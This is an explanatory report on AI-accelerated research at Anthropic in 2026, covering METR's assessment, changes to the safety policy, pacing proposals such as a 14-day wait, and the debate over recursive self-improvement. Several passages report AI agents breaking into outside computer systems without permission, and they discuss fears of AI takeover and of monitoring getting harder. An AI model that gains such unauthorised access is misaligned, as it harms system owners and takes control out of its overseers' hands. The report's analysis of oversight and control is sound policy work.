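In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had not met the earlier promise. An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision. The company later added that its current policy contained thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete accepted this but noted that Anthropic had originally also promised detailed tests for warning signs.

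By then Anthropic had two thresholds for AI research. The lower one was a model's ability to do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. It required ASL-3 security and a written case that the company had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. The higher one was a dramatic acceleration in AI progress. It required at least ASL-4 security, which would have to stop thieves working for a state.

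In February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped the promise to pause. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, the company replaced that promise with Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which are goals it publishes and grades itself against. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that promises by one company no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He argued that the world would be no safer if one company paused while the others kept going.

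Kaplan's argument is reasonable if competitors really would keep going, and Anthropic made the change openly. But competitors existed in 2023 too, and by the time Anthropic removed the promise, it had more to lose by keeping it. Tech Trenches puts Anthropic's value at about $4 billion when it made the promise and $380 billion in the month it removed it, but concedes that these dates don't show that the money caused the change. Anthropic kept the promise while it had little to lose by doing so, which is little evidence of whether it would have kept it near the threshold.

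Version 3.0 also committed Anthropic to publishing Risk Reports. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the first report's case on automated research and concluded that the evidence did not adequately support it. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff, which METR criticised for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the Risk Report drew heavily on non-public evidence.

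In September 2026 Anthropic found no sustained doubling of progress due to AI, so by its own assessment it had not crossed the threshold. It was getting close, though, and estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the technical document published with Claude Opus 5.5 that month.

Early in November, Anthropic amended the prospectus for its planned share sale. The newsletter Hyperdimensional quotes its new disclosure that the company "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatically accelerated progress. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report, Anthropic had not found that any current model crossed the threshold, but was still assessing the data. It admitted that it had not always recognised a significant acceleration immediately and might fail to again. It also said it did not currently expect to be able to let Claude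 design its successors without meaningful human oversight, and was considering a policy change that would keep people in control.

### METR's investigation

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR's staff studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's summary of the evidence it had access to. Anthropic supplied test scores for unreleased models, records of how efficient its algorithms had become, figures for training compute (the computing power used to train models), and data on staff numbers, code and spending on AI agents. METR also held about 15 interviews on various subjects, but not the most sensitive ones, and in a few cases Anthropic refused to share data.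 Two Anthropic researchers met METR's staff often, gathered data for them and commented on their analysis. Outsiders could hardly have understood so much material in 11 weeks without this help, but METR therefore relied on the company it was studying to explain the evidence.

The central measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the pooled test score that Cunningham and colleagues also used. METR estimated that the score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, Anthropic would make about two years' worth of its earlier progress in one year.

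METR's overall judgement was more cautious. It estimated roughly a doubling, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3, and Lifland and colleagues used that estimate in their November forecast. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks and compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's team had some disagreements about it.

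The unreleased models make a large difference to the estimated acceleration. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three of them, which finished training between July and October. Zvi points out that someone who looked only at released models could explain the data by a single jump, with progress otherwise continuing at its old speed. The document for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model had put the acceleration at 1.7 times, and METR attributed its own higher figure to data from newer, unreleased Anthropic models. Outsiders therefore could not have detected the full acceleration themselves.

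METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the present acceleration in AI progress. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of this acceleration, which METR considered very uncertain. Other causes had probably played a large part when progress first sped up in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI mostly helped them with their research and did little of it entirely alone, but METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

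In informal Slack polls, the company's staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, they had reported half that for Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because staff had put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company to the same degree. Randomised trials, which Davidson had recommended alongside surveys, also have problems. METR's (2026) study of software developers missed the tasks on which the developers expected AI to help most.

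METR found no significant shortage of ideas, data or computing power that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident in this conclusion, having changed its mind several times as it got more information.

The estimate could be wrong in either direction. The index favours tasks that a computer can check, so it may exaggerate progress on the messier work that people do. Anthropic's progress may also have been unusually slow between 2023 and 2025, which would make later progress look fast by comparison. On the other hand, the index has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's practical effects, and some of the growth rates METR examined had recently increased further.

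Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version, and it cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose only that material had been removed and how much its conclusions depended on it. METR acknowledged that the public would have to trust its judgement more than was ideal.

METR also published a shorter study that day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July had posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public Risk Report "overall understates" how much progress had accelerated.

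### Whether Anthropic has crossed the line

Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the investigation and did not see the unredacted report, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Progress has roughly doubled, and AI is probably the main reason.

Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold depends on how the definition is read, and an honest reader could conclude either way. Anthropic compares current progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, while METR compared it with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. If progress in Anthropic's baseline period was 20 per cent faster than in METR's, METR's figure of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6. The second condition is also open to interpretation. If AI caused 80 per cent of the increase from 1 to 1.9, AI alone accounts for a speed-up of about 1.7.

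Cotra also argues that doubling the rate of overall progress implies a much larger effect on the researchers. AI improves through better algorithms and more training compute. If each used to supply half of the progress, and compute is growing no faster than before, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about AI's share.

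Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, labour and experiments matter equally, so research output grows with the square root of each. Without more computing power for experiments, producing two to three times as much research would take four to nine times as much labour. Good ideas also become harder to find as people use up the easy ones, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour, and Cotra estimates about ten times as much.

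This is close to the figure of 12 from the Slack polls. Cotra finds the match striking, but it may be partly luck. If algorithms had to improve only 1.5 times as fast, the same calculation would give a little over twice the labour, and METR's range for overall progress easily allows that. Cotra calls her figure very uncertain.

### Objections to the estimate

Sceptics, including researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind according to Hyperdimensional, complained about the missing evidence. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and the company's responsible scaling officer, replied in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up would be commercially damaging and give other developers "a roadmap"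 for going faster, which would make the risks worse.

His reason follows from the scenario, because if AI research can accelerate itself, a description of how to do it is dangerous. Sutskever thought much the same about publishing science in a hard takeoff. A company with valuable secrets would also want to believe this. One compromise could be to show the full report to officials who could keep it confidential. Zvi supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic to obtain it.

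A more technical objection concerns computing power. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, but Hyperdimensional, whose author works at OpenAI, points out that companies also use enormous amounts of computing power to run their models. Anthropic's AI systems write code, design experiments and generate training data, and every leading developer has greatly increased its spending on such work since METR's baseline period. Perhaps Anthropic's progress doubled because it spent far more on this work.

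METR had data on Anthropic's spending on AI agents, so it probably did not overlook this. The objection also does not rule out AI as the cause, since a company that runs more AI researchers is still using AI to do research. But it does affect whether the speed-up can last. In the growth model, the stock of chips stays fixed and progress accelerates only because the AI improves. If Anthropic needs ever more chips to keep up its doubled pace, progress could slow when it can no longer afford them. METR's finding is therefore better evidence of a large speed-up than of a self-sustaining loop.

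Others doubt that the index measures the right abilities. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, argues that developers train their models specifically on problems whose answers a computer can check, and that such problems also dominate the tests. METR did not disclose which tests the index contained. Salvaggio cites a study in which AI agents tackled research questions from unpublished papers. The agents could build the experiments, but they didn't recognise when an approach had failed and they needed to start again.

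The experiment is evidence against full RSI, in which nobody would correct the agents. It is weaker evidence about Anthropic's present situation, where people choose the questions and AI helps answer them. McCandlish also reads METR as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. Hyperdimensional likewise sees ample evidence that AI is helping to build better AI at Anthropic, and almost none of full RSI. It accepts, though, that even this milder form of RSI could make AI much more dangerous within about a year.

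Salvaggio also points out that METR's report appeared two weeks before Anthropic was due to go public, at a hoped-for value of $1.4 trillion. News that Anthropic's research had doubled in speed could attract investors. AI companies give METR free use of their models, but it accepts no payment for its assessments. McCandlish said the process had begun earlier in the year, and Zvi notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration.

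### Measures of automation and feedback

Anthropic also uses its R&D Automation Index to track how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Benjamin Todd, whom Zvi quotes, projected from this trend that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

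The index is easier to track from month to month than the pace of progress, and it could give an earlier warning. But Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and AI's share of the work is not the same as its share of the results. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The remaining speed-up would have to come from AI helping with work that people still lead, which fits what Anthropic's staff told METR. A company that watched only the Automation Index could therefore miss most of the acceleration.

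The paper by Cunningham and colleagues is still the best attempt to measure the strength of the feedback loop, which neither the index nor METR's estimate measures. Its rough figures imply that research productivity doubles with every eight points gained on the Epoch index, but it would have to double with every five points for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips.

The two results are compatible. Progress can double even if each improvement contributes too little to the next to sustain the loop on its own, as long as the company keeps adding chips. METR's findings make it more likely that the loop has strengthened since Cunningham and colleagues made their estimate, because AI's contribution grew during 2026. But the two are not fully independent, since Cunningham also writes for METR and helped present the paper on its website.

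For a safety policy, the feedback loop matters more than the current speed. A company that doubles its pace only once gives everyone else time to adjust, but one whose pace keeps doubling may reach the next threshold before it has finished responding to the last. Anthropic's definition does not distinguish between these cases, and it would be hard to write one that did, because the growth model's two scenarios look almost identical in their first year.

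### Whether the threshold binds Anthropic

Anthropic wrote the definition, collects the data, decides what they show and can change the policy. Holden Karnofsky's *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024) gives the best defence of such an arrangement. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic the following year, argued that mature methods for managing AI risk could take decades to develop. He proposed that companies publish rough commitments early, then test and keep improving them, as they do with their products. In his view, critics should worry less about whether a first version was rigorous than about how often the company revised it and whether it eventually settled the open questions.

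By that standard, Anthropic's definition has improved. It used to refer vaguely to "dramatic acceleration", but now it specifies a doubling with a stated cause, and METR has tried to measure it. If Anthropic had been required to keep its 2023 wording, it would be using a worse test.

But Karnofsky's argument is a better reason to change how a threshold is defined than to change what a company must do after crossing it. Anthropic was applying what it had learned when it replaced a vague threshold with a number. It removed the promise to pause, however, because it had concluded that the drawbacks of pausing alone while others continued were too great, not because it had discovered that pausing was less useful against a dangerous model. A commitment that a company can withdraw for that reason will be weakest when the scenario begins to come true, because a lead will seem most valuable then.

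Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the original prospectus as making recursive self-improvement, or "closing the loop", the core of Anthropic's strategy, and as warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed. An investor who has read the prospectus could therefore see the doubling of progress, which Anthropic's safety policy treats as a danger sign, as evidence that the strategy is working.

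American securities law makes Anthropic liable for misleading statements in its prospectus, whereas nobody outside the company can enforce its voluntary safety policy. This may help explain why Anthropic warned that it might "imminently" meet its definition while it was still deciding whether it had done so. However, the law only requires the company to describe the risks accurately, not to reduce them.

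METR's investigation shows how much outside measurement can add. Anthropic's own reports put the speed-up at 1.5 and then 1.7, while METR put it at about 2 and thought the company might have passed its early warning point by July. But METR had access because Anthropic invited it, and Anthropic chose what the public could read. The threshold would constrain the company more if an outsider had a standing right to the data and decided whether the threshold had been crossed, and if the company could not then change the consequences before responding.

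By mid-November 2026, the threshold had mainly served to inform people. It gave Anthropic a reason to warn its investors and gave outsiders a definition to compare with METR's results. McCandlish promised a further report within weeks on where the company stood in relation to its policy, along with new safety and security measures.

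## The decisions of 2026 to slow down frontier development

On 30 November 2026, less than four weeks after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Dario Amodei announced that the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build better ones. He also called for a law that would make every leading developer wait two or three months. Both measures are forms of pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of frontier AI capability without stopping it. In June, Anthropic had discussed slowing down only as something the leading companies would do together.

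### From June to November

Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, on 4 June. *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025. Favaro and Clark thought full recursive self-improvement could do enormous good but might also increase the risk of people losing control of AI. SiliconANGLE (2026) described their remedy as a global agreement to slow down or temporarily pause the development of new frontier models.

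According to Scientific American, Anthropic loosely modeled this proposal on arms-control agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, and said that all the leading developers would have to take part and show credibly that they had slowed down. The proposal didn't require Anthropic to slow down until its rivals met those conditions. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine that he didn't think the proposal was a genuine call to slow down.

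In July, employees of AI companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. By August, according to Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement*, the biggest question in the debate over pacing was whether to curb the use of AI to design better AI.

Amodei took up the letter's phrase on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators much the same access as employees. Companies and governments in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, but Zvi reads its October prospectus as leaving the other two to the whole industry.

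In November Anthropic went a little further by itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that, besides the 14-day wait, the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) adds that it was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, and had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. Amodei called these steps experiments rather than permanent commitments. He also set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full RSI, and pacing of the frontier in general.

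OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

### Why Amodei changed his mind

Calls for a pause go back at least to 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, published an open letter asking for one. Amodei still thinks slowing down made little sense then, because nobody had a good use for the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently on their own or deceive people to any great extent. He wrote that studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

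Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it was helping to build its own next generation. The second was that in several incidents that year, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic had got into outside computer systems without permission. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but no better behaved group of agents could take over much of the internet. Faster progress leaves less time to correct such behaviour before it can do serious damage.

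Researchers could also study the same models, which Amodei called an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what goes wrong otherwise. He thought that if slowing down gained even a year or two before models reached critical levels of capability, researchers could use the time to greatly reduce the danger.

His argument about 2023 works better for research on AI behaviour than for other preparations. Governments could have used an earlier delay to pass laws, and companies could have used it to protect their models against theft. Anthropic was still working on that protection when it delayed a training run in late 2026. Waiting until models are dangerous enough to study also means slowing down when companies will find it hardest to give up a lead. Competition had already led Anthropic to drop its promise to pause.

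Amodei still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and believes companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

### Decisions based on RSI and decisions based on incidents

Anthropic and OpenAI slowed parts of their work several times in 2026, but only one of these decisions clearly came from concern about RSI.

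| Decision | Stated reason | Role of RSI |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September pause in training and evaluating its most capable models | Safety and security work, after incidents | None needed |
| Anthropic's suspension of some cybersecurity tests and riskier training | Agents reached outside systems during tests | None needed |
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | Protecting the model from theft; improving alignment | Possible, but unproven |
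| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Limiting the speed of RSI | Direct |

An agent that can break into other people's computers is dangerous even if it never improves itself, so OpenAI had reason enough to pause without expecting an intelligence explosion. Altman and Brockman wrote that the pause came at a "real competitive cost", as NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports.

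The six-week delay is harder to classify because Anthropic's descriptions of it varied. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the October prospectus mentioned a delay of more than a month to strengthen safeguards against the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and other intellectual property. In November, Amodei added better alignment as a reason and said that no incident had caused the delay. Theft would matter more than usual if the stolen model could do AI research, as Aschenbrenner warned. But a company would want to protect a product worth billions of dollars anyway, and neither stated reason depends on RSI.

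The 14-day wait passes the tests for influence much better. Amodei gave RSI as the reason when he announced it, and the restriction applies specifically to using AI to improve AI. But Anthropic probably gives up little by waiting, so the decision doesn't show how much it would give up because of the scenario. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could become longer.

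### How much time a waiting period buys

If each generation of AI has to help build the next, the number of generations in a year is at most 365 divided by the sum of the days it takes to build one and the days its developer has to wait before using it. For the wait, the table uses 75 days, the midpoint of the 60 to 90 days Amodei proposed as a legal requirement.

| Time to build a generation | No wait | 14-day wait | 75-day wait |
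|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 6.1 a year | 4.9 a year | 2.7 a year |
| 7 days | 52 a year | 17 a year | 4.5 a year |

A wait slows the loop more when each generation takes less time to build. A 14-day wait cuts the number of generations a year by about a fifth if each takes 60 days to build, but by two-thirds if each takes a week. Even if a company could build a new model instantly, a 14-day wait would limit it to using 26 generations a year, and a 75-day wait to five. Amodei compares the measure to a control rod, which limits the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

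A compulsory wait also rules out the most extreme outcome in Ord's analysis, because it stops the generation time from shrinking towards zero. Each generation could still be a much bigger step than the last.

These figures exaggerate the delay, however, because Anthropic can continue its research with the previous model during the wait. If the new model would make research 20 per cent faster, 14 days of work with the old model would take a little under 12 with the new one, so the company loses about two days. If the new model would double the speed of research, the company loses seven.

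Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the total effect using the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model. In the model, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delay is longer than a single wait because it builds up over several generations, but even 126 days is well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for. Each day of waiting added 2.6 days of delay with the 14-day wait and 2.1 with the 60-day wait. If that ratio doesn't rise for longer waits, delaying superintelligence by even one year would take a wait of nearly six months.

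Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports similar results. He estimates that the legal wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. This assumes that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. If Anthropic kept to its 14-day wait throughout takeoff, the delays would be about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. Lifland used models from the same group as Gould and Bostock did, so the similar results are not independent confirmation. He also stresses that his medians are very uncertain.

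The six-week training delay received more attention than the wait, but Lifland's model suggests that it postpones dangerous capabilities by much less, a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. While the training run is on hold, Anthropic's researchers can use the models they already have to keep improving the company's methods, which the run then benefits from. The delay may still be worthwhile if better security stops somebody from stealing the finished model.

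The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks even the 14-day wait is hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that only six more generations remain before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI. Six waits add up to 84 days if, as he assumes in Anthropic's favour, no progress happens during them. The figure of 37 days, which allows for continuing research, makes his criticism stronger.

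### What the exemptions leave open

Anthropic's restriction covers research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models", so the company may use a new model immediately for work on alignment, safety and security. This exemption is sensible because defenders gain little from waiting for the best tools. But research on how a model works internally may show how to make it more capable as well as safer. A team could in good faith call such work safety research during the 14 days, then use the results to train a better model.

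The effect of a wait also depends on what counts as a new model. Anthropic's wait applies to models that advance the frontier, and Amodei's legal version applies to models with "significantly greater capabilities". If a new version had to be 10 per cent better to trigger the wait, a company could double a model's capability through eight successive improvements of 9 per cent without waiting, unless regulators measured the total change. Under a strict rule, companies would instead be tempted to save up improvements and release them to their researchers in one large step, which is harder to study safely.

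It is also unclear how much the 14 days change. If Anthropic would have tested a new model for two weeks anyway before its researchers used it, the wait delays nothing. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date for the delayed training run or will see when it begins. It also notes that Amodei didn't promise to publish a log of the work done with a new model during its first 14 days.

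Embedded evaluators could check such a log, and Amodei suggested that they could judge what counts as capability research. But Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that the companies have not given evaluators as much access as an employee has, because they want to protect their intellectual property. To determine whether Anthropic had observed the wait, evaluators would need records of how it improves its models, which is the information it most wants to keep secret.

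### Limits on speed and limits on capability

Amodei's waiting period limits how quickly a developer may go from one generation to the next. Altman and Brockman want a limit on how capable AI may become, which would rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. They argue that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if its abilities were too far beyond their own.

The two kinds of limit take effect at different times. Suppose each generation takes 60 days and doubles capability, and that any wait delays the next generation by its full length. Without a limit, AI becomes a hundred times as capable in about 13 months. With a 75-day wait, this takes about two and a half years, but AI still reaches that level whether or not anybody has learned to control it. A limit set at ten times present capability would change nothing for more than six months, then stop progress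 until developers could show that they had adequate safeguards.

A capability limit needs a measure that rival companies can share. OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next word or part of a word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Developers can calculate perplexity during training, before the model does any research, so a threshold could give an early warning.

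But later training can make a model much better at long tasks without improving its predictions of ordinary text. Companies' figures would also be comparable only if they all used the same texts and kept them out of the training data. OpenAI decided to publish its own progress on perplexity although the figures are commercially sensitive. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* traces the proposal to an essay of 22 November in which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for shared measures of progress and of the ability to monitor AI.

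OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend mainly on monitorability, meaning whether people can tell what a model is doing, because monitoring has become harder as models have become more capable. It didn't specify a number, a timetable or a body to enforce the limit. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" and said the details would matter a great deal.

The fifth principle of Amodei's plan also sets capability thresholds. Developers could not train or deploy models that crossed them without matching improvements in safety and security. The two companies therefore agree on more than the headlines suggested, but Amodei adds a waiting period. A regulator could enforce the wait without deciding whether a model is safe, because it would only need to know when training ended and how the model was used afterwards. Thresholds would require a judgement about safety each time, and Lifland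 expects many disputes because the science of assessing these risks is so immature. He would rather limit the computing power companies may use for AI research.

None of this is law yet, and Tech Trenches found no bill text, sponsor or committee for the speed limit in Amodei's essay. It compares the essay with a 37-page draft bill that Anthropic was pitching to Congress in October. Under that draft, the government could halt a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model was an immediate threat, likely to kill or badly injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Amodei's November principles would give the government much broader power to block models, including those that companies use only internally.

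### Conitzer's game of starting RSI

Amodei will accept a longer wait only if his rivals have to accept it too. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer examined when this makes sense. He imagines two players, either companies or countries, each deciding whether to start RSI. A player that starts gains a benefit of 1 and causes expected damage of r to both players. A player that doesn't start gains nothing but still suffers the damage if the other starts.

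The table shows the result for one player. In the first three rows, the dangers add up, so two projects cause twice the expected damage of one.

| Damage r | Do the dangers add up? | Both start | Only this player starts | Only the rival starts | Neither starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | Yes | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 3/4 | Yes | −0.5 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0 |
| 3/2 | Yes | −2 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
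| 3/2 | No | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |

If r is 1/4, each player does better by starting, whatever the other does, and if both start, both are better off than if neither had. If r is 3/4, each player still does better by starting, but if both start, both are worse off than if neither had, which is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If r is 3/2, starting hurts even the player who does it, so a selfish player would hold back even if its rival went ahead. When the dangers add together, the dilemma exists only for r between 1/2 and 1.

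The last row covers the case where a second project adds no danger. This would be true if, for example, RSI either always ended in disaster or never did. A player whose rival holds back should hold back too. But if the rival starts, the player already faces the full danger and can reduce its loss from 1.5 to 0.5 by starting too. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt. Both players prefer that nobody starts, but each will hold back only if it trusts the other to do the same.

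Conitzer compares this to two tenants who share a house that may be extremely flammable. If the house is flammable and one tenant lights candles, it will burn down whatever the other does, so the other may as well enjoy candles too. Yet a tenant living there alone wouldn't light any. Conitzer thinks the two could end up doing this out of habit, because they have always burned tiny candles that gave off little heat. When only large candles are later available, each still expects the other to light them. AI companies are similarly used to everybody pushing ahead, although RSI may have made that much more dangerous.

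Any agreement between Anthropic and OpenAI would need a penalty for cheating if the companies are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each gains by breaking its promise. In a Stag Hunt, neither wants to cheat as long as it can see that the other is keeping its word, so reliable inspection may be enough. Conitzer suspects the truth lies between his two assumptions about danger. If a second project added half as much damage as the first, the game with r at 3/2 would still be a Stag Hunt.

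The game also shows what divides Häggström from Amodei. Häggström believes that a company on track to destroy the world should stop unconditionally. If r is 3/2 and the dangers add up, a company that stops while its rival continues reduces the harm to both, improving its own result from −2 to −1.5. If a second project adds no danger, stopping alone makes the company worse off and leaves the rival's result unchanged. The calculation leaves out the possibility that a company's decision to stop would alarm governments into acting, which is an important part of the case for stopping alone.

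Real companies also disagree about r. A company that estimates r at 3/2 may face a rival that estimates it at 1/4 and will start regardless. If the cautious company thinks that a second project adds no danger, it will then start too, so one optimistic company can lead both to start. Conitzer's model treats RSI as a single decision, while the companies are gradually giving AI a larger part in their research. He suggests that people could make the choice more clear-cut by defining a red line.

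His deeper worry is that nobody knows what r is or even what it should measure. At a meeting in October, he joined a group trying to list the conditions under which starting RSI would make sense. The suggestions ranged from reducing weaknesses in computer security to ensuring the resulting AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks some members were imagining a much stronger version of present AI, others AI that controls factories and robots, and others AI whose thinking people could not understand at all. He notes that in June Favaro and Clark expected less dramatic results, writing that hospitals, elections and markets would still change at their own pace.

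### Whether China would take the lead

The main argument against the United States slowing down alone is also that a rival would carry on. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes the common assumption that Chinese developers would continue at the same speed. They learn from American models, copy proven methods and train on similar data, so they would have less to follow if American companies slowed down. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it could not follow so closely.

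ChinaTalk concludes that limits on computing power or automated research would cause the United States to lose part of its lead, but probably not all of it. This supports a wait of a few months. Lifland and his colleagues want a slowdown of many years, because they don't believe that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence. The American lead is too short for that, so they want the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to reach an agreement with China.

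### Calls for immediate limits

Two weeks after Amodei's first essay, the Future of Life Institute called for stronger measures. In *We must pressure AI companies*, its policy director, Brakel (2026), urged governments to make companies limit their use of RSI immediately, until researchers knew how to make it safe. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, had made the same demand. Brakel also called for investment in hardware that could verify compliance with an international agreement, and insisted that new rules must not shield companies from liability. Amodei agreed with him about liability in November.

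Brakel's demand reverses the burden of proof. Amodei's rule lets a developer use a new model to build its successor once the time is up, even if the developer has learned nothing in the meantime, whereas Brakel would keep the restriction until the safety research was finished. It is hard to decide when that research is finished, as Conitzer's group discovered. Brakel also didn't specify which uses of AI to limit. Anthropic has for years used AI models to write code that filters training data and to make calculations on its chips more efficient, and few people regard these uses as dangerous.

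After METR's report, others asked for more than limits. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano predicted that AI might be able to take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause until alignment and security were much better, according to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). In Congress, Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders proposed to outlaw superintelligence. Casar answered Amodei's November essay with "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

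### Weak and strong recursion

Dean Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional and works at OpenAI, thinks that the fear of RSI has become too broad. He distinguishes weak recursion, in which a technology is an important input for making more and better versions of itself, from strong recursion, in which a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor on its own. Metalsmiths who used iron tools to produce more iron and railways that carried the materials for new railways are examples of weak recursion. As far as anybody knows, strong recursion has never happened.

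Ball supports laws against strong recursion. He wants people to control the development of AI "not just in name but in actual fact", and favours embedded evaluators, audits and the disclosure of worrying incidents. But he opposes a ban on using AI to make better AI, because it would slow progress in medicine and materials and deprive safety researchers of tools they need to monitor AI agents and find weaknesses in software. He compares the fear of RSI to the way parts of the climate movement, in his view, went from opposing carbon emissions to opposing energy use in general.

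Ball's employer is also trying to build an automated researcher, and would benefit from rules that left weak recursion alone. Ball says he speaks only for himself, and his argument deserves an answer on its merits. It is a good argument against prohibiting every use of AI in AI research, but a weaker one against Amodei's waiting period, which Ball had not seen when he wrote, because developers could keep using their older models during the wait and the new one afterward.

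The distinction is less helpful for deciding when to act. Ball himself accepts that weak recursion could soon make AI much more dangerous. Progress can accelerate even while people still choose the goals and approve each step. Amodei treats recursive self-improvement as a broad spectrum and wants a limit to take effect before the extreme end.

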